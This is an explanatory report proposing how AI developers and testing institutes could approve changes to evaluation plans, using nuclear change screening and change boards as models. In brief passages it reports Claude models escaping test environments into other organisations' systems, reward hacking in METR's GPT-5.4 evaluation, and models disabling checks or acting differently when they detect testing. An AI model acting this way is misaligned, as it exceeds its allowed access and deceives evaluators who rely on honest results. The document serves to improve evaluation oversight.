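# How AI developers and testing institutes can approve changes to an agreed evaluation plan

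## What an evaluation plan fixes, and why it changes before release

An evaluation plan is a written agreement between an AI developer and a testing institute. It sets out what the institute will test, on which version of the model, with what settings and scoring, and what each result would imply. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities before release, and outside institutes often do too. Some of these institutes are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others, such as METR and Apollo Research, are independent organisations.

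The developer and the testing institute write the plan before the institute has worked with the model, so some of it will probably turn out wrong. The developer may finish a newer version halfway through, some of the test tasks may prove faulty, or the model may do something nobody planned for. Someone has to decide, often within days, whether the plan may change, and that decision can alter the evaluation's conclusion. Three arrangements could handle such changes. A change board is a standing group with members from both sides that approves or rejects requests. An independent monitor is a person or committee outside both test teams who reviews the requests. A pre-agreed decision rule is a condition and a response that both sides write into the plan at the start, so nobody has to approve the change when the condition arises.

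### What each side controls

The developer controls the model and chooses which checkpoint (a version saved during training) the institute receives, whether the safeguards are on, and when to release the model. The institute controls its own tasks, methods and conclusions.

Testers and developers each want a lot from the other, and each withholds something. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model that answers any request, the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log its tests, and it does not want to reveal its full methodology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes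 what the company offers testers: early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards, some internal results, no retention of their data where they need that, and, for several organisations, a view of the model's written reasoning.

Because of this secrecy, one side may have to approve a change on evidence it cannot fully inspect. An institute may report that a task is broken but decline to show the task. A developer may report that a new checkpoint is almost the same as the old one but decline to show what training it has had since.

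The developer also has more power than the testing institute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. An institute can refuse to endorse a conclusion, but under a voluntary arrangement it cannot hold back a launch.

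### What the plan fixes

Published guidance mostly describes how institutes prepare their own tests, rather than plans signed by both sides. UK AISI uses a process it calls preregistration, in which it designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts the report of results, before it starts setting up the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes the settings that an evaluator should choose and record. The table combines these sources with OpenAI's contract terms into a list for a joint plan. The list is a proposal, not any institute's template.

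| Item | What the plan states | What a later change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | The ability or safeguard in question, defined narrowly enough to measure | Leave the tasks measuring something else |
| Checkpoint | The exact saved version of the model | Make earlier results irrelevant to the model that ships |
| Harness | The prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model works | Raise or lower scores with no change in the model |
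| Token budget | How much text the model may generate on a task, and how many attempts it gets | Raise scores if the budget grows |
| Safeguards | On, off, or both in turn | Switch the question from ability to protection |
| Scoring | The grader, the marking scheme, and how repeated attempts combine into one score | Turn failures into passes, or the reverse |
| Thresholds | The result that triggers a response, and the response | Remove or create an obligation |
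| Dates | First access, end of testing, report, planned release | Cut whole tests out of the plan |
| Publication | Who publishes what, and after whose review | Keep a finding from readers |

Some of these items should be fixed more firmly than others. The Network's guidance separates how a model generates its answers from how evaluators judge them. Judging should always stay the same across the models under comparison, but generation can differ, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. UK AISI makes a similar distinction. Its preregistration covers the tasks, the human or model baselines, the scoring, the expected headline statements and the rules for tuning prompts, but not the final prompts, setup or technical settings. A sensible plan therefore allows some changes without approval.

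Evaluators can rewrite prompts as often as they like without distorting the result if they tune on some tasks and take the reported score from others. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments and 70 to 80% for tuning, and leaving 20 to 30% untouched until the final run. Evaluators should still record what they changed in each round, why, and what effect it had.

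Thresholds are the least settled part of an evaluation plan. UK AISI described a longer-term ambition to attach a set of evaluations to each dangerous capability and to define in advance which results would cross a threshold. It said that any thresholds would also need a framework shared with the companies. A joint plan that states what every result would imply therefore goes beyond what UK AISI said it was doing at the time.

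The developer has more control over publication than the assessor, at least in the contracts OpenAI has excerpted. An assessor must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing its work, and the outputs of unreleased models count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never ties payment to the results. Even so, an assessor that wanted to publish more than the plan allowed would need the developer's consent, whatever the reason.

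### Why the plan changes

Evaluation plans most often change because the developer produces a new checkpoint. Developers hand over early versions because waiting for the final one would leave little time to test it. UK AISI has considered running most of its tests on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar to the model that will be released, but it says that how to define "similar" precisely is an open scientific question. Without that definition, each time the checkpoint changes, someone has to judge which results still apply and which tests to repeat.

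Late access to the model can also force testers to cut the plan. UK AISI allows one to two weeks for a round of automated tests with quality checks and a report, and several weeks for its most intensive work with human experts. If the model arrives late and the release date doesn't move, testers have to drop some of the tasks, some of the repeated attempts, or the expert testing altogether. Preparing everything beforehand, as UK AISI does, reduces how much they lose but can't replace the missing testing time.

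Tasks can also be faulty. The Network's guidance lists ways a model can score well without solving the problem, such as looking up the answer online, disabling the check it is failing, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The tasks or their answers may also have been in the model's training data, a related fault called contamination. Other faults lower scores. A misconfigured server can run a weakened version of the model, and an unclear instruction can cause refusals unrelated to ability. Some models also behave differently when something in a task suggests they are being tested. The guidance advises evaluators to read the records of individual runs, document each fault, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and note the remedy. Evaluators will often find these faults only after seeing some results, and strange scores are one of the best clues.

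A plan may also need to change because the model shows unexpected capabilities. Under UK AISI's tiered approach, worrying results from quick automated tests lead to slower, deeper tests that need more staff and time. Unexpected capabilities can also make the testing itself dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases, all disclosed by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for such incidents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise carrying out a structured risk assessment before an evaluation begins, and starting or restarting the evaluation only when leadership is satisfied. A joint test has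 two leaderships, so its plan would need to name the one that decides or require both to approve.

### A hypothetical case: twelve tasks removed

Suppose that an institute gives a model 120 tasks, and that under the plan a score above 50% obliges the developer to add stronger safeguards before release. The model solves 63 tasks, or 52.5%. Reviewers then go through the solved tasks and conclude that twelve of them are contaminated. They drop those twelve. The score becomes 51 out of 108, or 47.2%, and the obligation disappears. (The case and all its numbers are invented.)

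The removal may well be right. A model that has memorised an answer has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, so leaving such tasks in would overstate its ability. But the reviewers chose the removal after they knew the score, and they searched only the solved tasks, where removing a task could only lower the score. If they searched the 57 failures just as carefully, they might find seven tasks so badly built that no correct answer could pass. Removing those seven as well would make the score 51 out of 101, or 50.5%, and the obligation would apply again. Each removal is defensible on its own, but whether the obligation applies depends on which tasks the reviewers searched.

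If reviewers remove six of the solved tasks, the score falls from 63/120 (52.5%) to 57/114, which is exactly 50% and so no longer above the threshold. Chance alone could also have moved the score that far. If the 120 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the first score is √(0.525 × 0.475 / 120), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the score was only 2.5 points above the threshold. The test therefore never clearly showed whether the model was above or below 50%. A sharp threshold still forces a yes or no, which gives both sides a reason to argue over single tasks.

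This can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. A developer with a launch date has a motive to scrutinize the tasks its model solved, while an institute that spent months writing the tasks has a motive to defend them. Removing the same twelve tasks would raise much less suspicion if someone had chosen them before the run, or without knowing which tasks the model had solved.

### The footing of present agreements

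Developers mostly give institutes access voluntarily. In the United States, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2024, announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set up access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute, which is part of NIST, was later renamed CAISI. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the new administration's priorities; MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security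 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements. The government has since renamed the centre CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

A second American channel is harder to examine. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their models, and gave the National Security Agency a central role, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released the text in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

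UK AISI also works by voluntary agreement and receives models before deployment on that basis.

Legal duties affect changes to an evaluation plan only indirectly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Safety and Security Chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the test should measure what it claims to measure, the result should hold outside the test, and others should be able to reproduce the result. A team that changed its harness halfway through and kept no record would struggle to show that anyone could do so.

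Illinois has gone further than other American states on outside scrutiny by requiring an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit as the step beyond the laws of California and New York. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to undergo audits and publish a safety framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both duties fall on large developers, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

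The auditor's job under the Act is to check whether the developer has complied with the Act's framework and reporting duties, which is separate from testing models. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. The section that imposes these duties does not require a developer to agree an evaluation plan with anyone. The Act's one rule about changes applies at a higher level, to the safety framework. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Changes to an evaluation plan can be just as consequential, but no such rule covers them.

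The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to four layers of control. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the company's controls work. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so each company settles the terms with its own evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet this commitment. Some of that work will be embedded assessments, in which outsiders work with access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

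### When the model never arrives

A voluntary arrangement does not guarantee that a testing institute can test a model before release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI for testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests, the article reports. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

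Later that month, Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites an unnamed US official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg and that OpenAI declined to comment.

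In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit described this as the reversal of a US policy. Asked how long it would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

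UK AISI was not shut out of every model. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express noted. But the episode shows that an institute can lose all access to a particular model, and that a government that is not party to the evaluation plan can make that decision. A change procedure between developer and institute cannot prevent that. Any such procedure is also limited in what it can demand, because a developer that dislikes a ruling can decline to submit its next model.

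### Whether any published agreement says how to change a plan

As of November 2026, the published material from the agreements above contains no joint procedure for changing an evaluation plan. NIST announced the CAISI agreements but did not include their texts. Its May 2026 announcement describes them as "drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements", which does not specify who may use that flexibility or how. The contract excerpts from OpenAI cover publication and confidentiality.

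This is weak evidence about what the parties have agreed in private. One of OpenAI's excerpts makes the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor under such a contract might have a detailed change procedure but need permission to publish it.

In the closest documented practice, outside assessors proposed changes to a developer's method, rather than the reverse. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could train the models to do. Over several weeks, the assessors saw results and details of the method and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. The process included written requests, decisions and published reasons, but OpenAI made every decision itself.

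## Proposing a change and judging how much review it needs

There is no published procedure for starting a change to an evaluation plan, so the following is a proposal. A workable procedure could have two steps. First, someone files a change request, a written document that states the change, the reason for it and its expected effect. Then one person from the developer and one from the testing institute judge how much review the request needs, so that a spelling correction doesn't have to wait for the same review as a new scoring rule. AI testing has little documented practice in making this judgment, but American nuclear regulation has a lot, including one well-documented failure.

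### Filing the request

Either side's test lead or security officer should be able to file a request, as should the independent monitor if the plan has one. Test leads will probably find most of the faults, but a security officer may see a danger that both test leads would rather work around because dealing with it takes up testing days. Everyone else would go through one of these people, so that each request has one person who can answer questions about it. An engineer whose test lead refuses to file could take the problem to the monitor.

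The table gives a possible form, with an invented example in which an institute's test lead wants to let a model generate more text on cyber tasks.

| Field (proposal) | What the proposer writes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | The part of the plan that would change, and the plan's version | Token budget for cyber tasks, version 1.2 |
| Old and new text | Both wordings in full | "10 million tokens per attempt" becomes "100 million tokens per attempt" |
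| Reason | What the plan got wrong | Many runs reach the limit while the model is still making progress |
| Effect on the conclusion | Likely direction and size, and any threshold within reach | Scores will rise, perhaps past the threshold for stronger safeguards |
| Effect on danger | Any added time, tools or access for the model | Longer runs inside the same closed network |
| Tests to rerun | Results that would no longer hold | All cyber tasks, on this model and on the older one used for comparison |
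| Results seen | What the proposer and any helpers already know | Scores and run records for 30 of 80 tasks |
| Related requests | Earlier requests on the same clause or the same result | None |

A useful reason for a change names the assumption that has failed, so that reviewers know what evidence to ask for. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts should review the list. Two of those assumptions are that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous activity, and that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. They were writing about regulation, but their idea also suits change requests, because many requests claim that one of these assumptions is false. For example, a task may be a poor stand-in because an attacker could bypass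 it, or a budget may cut runs too short for testers to see everything the model can do.

How a change affects the conclusion depends on what the plan is meant to measure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do at its best, tests of how well safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A test of a model's best performance should use the strongest credible setup, while a comparison should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. The same change can improve one part of a plan and spoil another. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness condensed and kept the important context during long runs. Adding that feature halfway through an evaluation would give a better estimate of GPT-5.5's ability, but testers could not compare the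 new scores with those of a model that had run without it unless they reran that model too.

A coordinator named by both sides in the plan would check that the form is complete before anyone considers the merits of the request. The coordinator could come from either side, since the job is only to check that every field has a usable answer. An institute that will not reveal a task could describe the type of fault on the form and show the task itself to the monitor. The coordinator would also record incomplete requests in the change log, so that nobody could withdraw an awkward one without a record. Most gaps need not delay the decision about how much review a request needs, but a request that lacks a statement of which results have been seen should go no further unless it concerns an emergency.

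### Why the results seen matter most

Reviewers can later check most of the form against the plan and the run records. But they can't easily reconstruct what the proposer knew when writing it, and that knowledge affects how much they should trust the rest of the form.

Suppose a scoring rule is faulty, testers could defend any of five repairs, and each repair has a 30% chance of putting the model's score below a threshold. A tester who picks a repair before seeing any scores will get a score below the threshold 30% of the time. If the repairs are independent, a tester who tries all five and then argues for whichever gives a low score can get below the threshold 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Real repairs would overlap heavily, so the gap would be smaller, but it would still exist. As in the 120-task example, it can arise without anyone cheating.

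Evaluators already apply this reasoning to prompts and settings by tuning them on tasks kept separate from the final ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists tuning on the data used for reported results among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. A change to the plan can introduce the same mistake, and it can also move the threshold or remove the test.

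People who have seen results should still be allowed to propose changes, because otherwise faults found through strange scores would go unfixed. Reviewers should use the proposer's statement of which results they have seen to decide what to ask for. If the proposer has seen none, the reason for the change may be enough. If the proposer knows which tasks the model solved, reviewers could ask someone who doesn't know to apply the new rule, or ask for as careful a search of the failed tasks as of the solved ones.

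"Results" must include more than the institute's final scores. A developer that has run its own cyber tests on the same checkpoint can guess how the institute's tests will turn out, so its proposers should declare those results too. They should also declare whether anyone at the company could read logs of the institute's tests, and any informal remarks about the scores, such as a comment on a call that they are "looking high". The Network advises evaluators to label each log as belonging to a debugging, development or final run. If the testing platform also recorded who opened which logs, the coordinator could check what the proposers declared about log access, but not about informal remarks.

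### How nuclear operators screen changes

The licence for an American nuclear plant is based on a document called the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the analyses that show it is safe. Plants change constantly, and a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, defines which changes operators may make without prior approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

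The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments"* (2016) describes how a nuclear plant's operator reviews a proposed change. The operator's staff check whether the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence and whether another regulation governs it. Then they screen it by asking whether it could adversely affect what the plant's systems are designed to do. If it could, they write a full evaluation against the rule's criteria. They keep the records and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

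The rule, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lists eight criteria. If a change meets any of them, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making it. The criteria fall into five groups, and each group suggests a question for people deciding how much review a change to an evaluation plan needs.

| Under 10 CFR 50.59, approval is necessary if the change would | Question for an evaluation plan (proposal) |
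|---|---|
| Make an accident, or a failure of safety equipment, more than minimally more likely | Does it make harm during testing more likely, for example by giving the model new tools or network access? |
| Make the consequences more than minimally worse | Would harm during testing be worse, for example because real systems are within reach? |
| Create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a failure with a new result | Could the testing go wrong in a way that its risk assessment doesn't cover? |
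| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Does it alter a threshold, or could it move a result across one? |
| Depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis | Does it alter the tasks, harness, budget, scoring or checkpoint so that old and new results may not be comparable? |

A yes to any of the questions would make the change material, meaning that it could alter the conclusion or the danger of running the tests. A plan could add its own questions, such as whether the change drops a test altogether. The NRC (2026) set a precedent for tailoring the questions in June, when it endorsed a separate method for plants licensed on a different, risk-informed basis.

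The criterion about methods has an exception that lets an operator alter an element of its method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". In an AI evaluation, a conservative result would make the model look more dangerous. Copying the whole exception would let an institute change the method without asking the developer whenever the change raised scores. That seems too generous, since a false alarm can delay a launch and a developer has a fair claim to be heard before that happens. "Essentially the same" is the better half to borrow. If testers run the old and new methods side by side and the results differ by less than a margin fixed beforehand in the plan, they could record the change and carry on. The comparison has to be large enough to detect a difference of that size, because a handful of tasks will often show no difference even when there is one.

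Few changes screened under the nuclear rule need a full evaluation. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that operators carried out about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, which led to about five full evaluations. Operators applied for a licence amendment on these criteria alone about once per site every ten years. In one example from the audit, an operator added a device to let floodwater out, screened the change and concluded that it needed no full evaluation. NRC inspectors later read the screening record and agreed.

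With such a filter, safety depends heavily on the screening, which the NRC checks by inspecting samples. The two-yearly summaries add little to that check because the NRC decided that its headquarters would stop reviewing them from October 2016.

### Where nuclear screening went wrong

The wording caused some of the trouble. NRC staff told the auditors that the industry guidance didn't clearly define a "more than minimal" increase in the likelihood of an accident and had too few examples of violations. One inspector with over ten years' experience went back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. The official in charge of the process thought the guidance was the best in existence and had not heard most of the inspectors' complaints. An evaluation plan that uses "could alter the conclusion" as its test for changes would have the same weakness. The developer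 and the testing institute could reduce it by attaching a dozen sorted examples of changes before testing starts.

The more serious failure was at the San Onofre plant in southern California. Around 2010 its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in two reactors. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* recounts that Edison relied on 10 CFR 50.59 to do this without the NRC's prior approval. In January 2012 a small radiation leak led to the discovery of unusual damage to hundreds of tubes in the nearly new generators. Edison never restarted the plant and closed it the following year, according to KPBS. Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Notice of Violation for San Onofre* reports that the supplier, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had used a flawed computer model and that the NRC cited Edison for failing to vet the design properly.

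The NRC had inspected Edison's use of the rule in 2009 and let the replacement go ahead. Members of Congress and public interest groups later questioned this, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether the change had needed an amendment. It found "no assurance that NRC reached the correct conclusion" in that inspection, as quoted in The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*.

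People still disagreed about what the rule allowed. Everyone accepted that an operator could replace a component like for like. The NRC and Edison said that the rule also covered replacements of similar design, according to Utility Dive. A former NRC official told the inspector general that an amendment review might have exposed the flaw. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because a reviewer could have believed the same computer model that Edison did.

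An AI developer may sincerely believe that a new checkpoint is almost the same as the old one. Edison's case suggests that the people deciding how much review the change needs should ask for evidence, such as results from the same sample of tasks run on both checkpoints, before accepting the developer's description. It also suggests that the proposer shouldn't make that decision. Edison judged its own change at San Onofre, and the outside check came too late or was too weak to help.

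### Four routes

A proposed procedure would assign every request to one of four routes. The people sorting requests would ask these questions in order and stop at the first yes.

1. Would waiting for approval risk harm? Then it is an emergency change. Someone acts at once and others review the action afterwards.
2. Does the plan already contain a rule for exactly this situation? Then the rule applies. Someone confirms that the condition has arisen, carries out the response and records both.
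3. Is the answer to any of the screening questions yes? Then the change is material and needs a decision before it takes effect.
4. If none of these applies, the testers make the change and record it, with a sentence on why it isn't material.

The emergency route should cover only steps that stop or contain something, such as ending a run or cutting a network connection. Claude models got out of test environments in the cases that Anthropic disclosed, and nobody should need a signature to disconnect a model that is doing this. Restarting or rescoring the test should not go through the emergency route, however close the launch date.

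The question about existing rules comes before the question about materiality because a pre-agreed decision rule can authorise even a very large change, which both sides approved when they signed the plan. But the condition and the response must both fit without interpretation, and many present triggers would fail that test. For example, the AI Security Institute moves up a tier of testing when results suggest a relevant increase in ability. That works inside one institute, where the same people define "relevant" and act on it. In a joint plan, the developer and the institute could interpret "relevant" differently, and the request would then need a decision.

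Changes that only need recording might include replacing a crashed server with an identical one or correcting a spelling mistake in the report template. Software version numbers are not a reliable way to identify such changes, because a small edit can have a large effect. The Network recommends labelling evaluations with three-part numbers, in which the first part marks a significant change of design, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. Under this scheme, correcting one line in a grader would count as a bug fix, even though it can turn a hundred failures into passes.

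Two people, one from each side, should sort each request, and neither should be the person who filed it. They would answer the questions separately, and if they chose different routes, the stricter would apply. From most to least strict, the routes are a material decision, using an existing rule, and recording alone. The emergency route is not part of this ranking because it allows action before approval. If the sorters doubt whether an emergency exists, the tester should pause the affected run, which is nearly always safe, and treat everything else in the request as material.

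The stricter route is better when in doubt because missing a material change usually does much more harm than an unnecessary review. For example, if an unnecessary review takes half a day and a material change that goes unreviewed causes ten days of retesting, review is worthwhile whenever the chance that the change is material exceeds 5%. These numbers are invented, and the balance shifts near the end of the testing window, when half a day may be all that is left. Mistakes are also harder to correct later than they are at a nuclear plant. If an inspector finds a mistake in a plant's screening record a year later, the plant can still be fixed, but by then an AI developer may have released the model to millions of people.

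A cautious or obstructive sorter could send every request for a decision, until the decision-makers stop reading carefully. It would help to require sorters to name the question they answered yes to or couldn't answer, and to let decision-makers return a request as immaterial and add it to the list of examples. If they repeatedly return one side's requests this way, the change log will show the pattern.

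### Large changes in small pieces

Someone who wants to avoid a decision could split one material change into several requests that each look harmless. This can also happen by accident, when testers fix one small fault after another.

In 1999 the NRC's staff proposed a threshold for minimal changes under the nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59. An increase in an accident's consequences would count as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory guideline. In a letter published by the NRC, an advisory committee objected that the figure lacked sufficient justification and raised the question of how to manage incremental changes. The rule treats the safety report as including earlier changes, so each new change starts from the latest position. If every change used the full 10% of the remaining gap, seven changes would use up about 52% of the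 original gap (1 − 0.9⁷).

A proposed revision of the rule would add a limit on total risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) explains that operators could use calculated risk to show that an increase is minimal. A single change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the frequency of reactor core damage, and the cumulative frequency would have to stay below 10⁻⁴. That limit is high, since it would take 200 changes of the largest size to reach it from zero. The NRC issued the proposal in July 2026 and aimed to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

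An evaluation plan needs a tighter limit than that, because a few percentage points can decide the outcome. The simplest safeguard would be to compare every change with the last version that both sides approved in full, and to add up the effects of all changes since then. Suppose a model scores 53%, the threshold is 50%, and a developer files four requests that would each lower the score by one point. No single request would bring the score below the threshold, but together they would lower it to 49%. The sorters would therefore treat all four as one material change, including any that testers had already made and recorded. The total would reset only when both sides approved the whole plan again.

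Adding up the scores of separate changes can miss how they interact. A longer budget and a new software tool may each be harmless alone, but together let the model finish an attack that it couldn't finish with either. Sorters should therefore read requests that affect the same test together, whatever the estimated effect of each. They should also watch for proposers who hide one material edit among thirty trivial ones. If every clause has its own line on the form, sorters can take the material edit out and let the rest go through.

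### Three cases with numbers

Three cases in OpenAI's playbook show how much a change in method can matter. None arose under a joint change procedure, so the routes here are hypothetical.

In UK AISI's cyber range tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If a plan had fixed the budget at 10 million, that increase would be a material change. If the 59% is a relative gain, a model that scored 35% with the smaller budget could score about 56% with the larger one, crossing a 50% threshold. Testers would also need to run any older model with the larger budget before comparing it with the new one. The larger budget is the more cautious choice, and an institute would have good reason to ask for it, but the developer should still have a say in whether the old threshold makes sense at the new budget.

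But both sides could have foreseen this case. If the plan had required testers to move to 100 million tokens whenever scores were still rising at 10 million, and had set a threshold for each budget, the request would follow the pre-agreed route. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so testers didn't find the model's limit even with the larger budget. OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound and considering the expected cost of each successful solution, since an attacker may be able to afford many failures.

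METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 went in the opposite direction. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human would take. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, where a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

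That correction looks right, but it would still need a decision if the plan hadn't provided for it. It cut the headline figure by more than half, and it came after people had seen the results. Under a hypothetical threshold of 8 hours, it would have removed the developer's obligation to act. Reviewers might be more comfortable because METR is independent and had no launch at stake, but the correction should still go through the same review process.

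The plan could cover part of this case in advance by counting any run with confirmed reward hacking as a failure. Someone would still have to judge which runs qualify, and each judgement could change the estimate. The plan would therefore need to define the behaviour, name the judges and hide from them how each ruling affected the estimate. If the judges couldn't agree on whether a shortcut counted, they would refer the case for a decision. OpenAI says that reports should show which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on disqualifying them. The disqualified runs are also worth reporting because a model that can fool its grader may be dangerous in a way the time horizon doesn't measure.

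In the third case, Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its set of tasks and moved from the Vivaria testing framework to Inspect. METR reported the change and evaluated models again under the new setup. If an institute asked to do this in the middle of a joint test, the new tasks alone would make the request material, since they change what the test measures. Changing only the framework might only need to be recorded if the same tasks gave essentially the same results in both. But if testers changed both at once, they couldn't tell which change had affected the scores, so the sorters should keep the two in one request.

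That request would list tests to rerun on every model in the comparison, and few testing windows are long enough to rerun them all. METR uses the same tasks and scoring methods for all the estimates it reports together. A joint plan could do the same by saving a new task set for the next model, unless the old set is too faulty to use.

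## Joint change boards

Once the sorters have found a change to be material, a joint change board would approve or reject it. Engineering projects and IT departments have used similar boards for decades. A configuration control board decides on changes to the approved design of a product such as a spacecraft, and a change advisory board reviews changes to an organisation's computer systems. These boards usually answer to one organisation, but a joint change board would answer to both a developer and a testing institute, which may want opposite outcomes. The design described here is a proposal that borrows from other fields.

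### How existing boards work

NASA uses boards as part of configuration management, the practice of tracking what a product consists of and controlling each change to it. The agency follows EIA-649, a standard from the engineering body SAE. NASA's edition has 37 principles under five functions: planning, identifying what to control, managing changes, recording their status and verifying the outcome. The US Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020) gives advice on the subject for defence systems, but nobody can cite it as a requirement.

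A board protects a baseline, the product description that everyone has agreed on. At NASA, the chair has authority over changes to the project, and members must be able to commit the teams they represent so that a manager can't later undo the board's decision. NASA's handbook chapter gives no quorum or voting rule, and probably neither is needed, because the chair can settle disagreements.

The US Defense Contract Management Agency's manual *Information Technology Change/Configuration Management (CM-1)* (2021) describes a change advisory board in more detail. The chair selects the requests and decides who attends. A secretariat sends out the papers at least 48 hours before the meeting. Members who can't come send a proxy who can decide for them. The members then recommend carrying out the change, analysing it further, deferring it or cancelling it. The secretariat takes minutes and collects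 signatures from the chair and the members.

A board's decisions depend on the quality of the documents it receives. SEBoK's *Configuration Management Implementation*, part of a reference work on systems engineering, describes an extra step for large teams and complex products, in which a technical review board first checks that the information is correct and complete, then prepares options for the control board.

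Someone has to check that each change was made as approved. NASA's change management process includes this check. At DCMA, the requester reviews the change before anyone closes the file, and whoever authorised the change must review it if it fails, even partly.

NASA also grants waivers, which release a project from a requirement without changing the baseline. A joint plan could allow waivers too. If a server failure limited one test to three attempts per task instead of five, both sides could judge that exception as strictly as any other change, but the plan would still specify five attempts for the next model.

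### Whether the developer should vote on test methods

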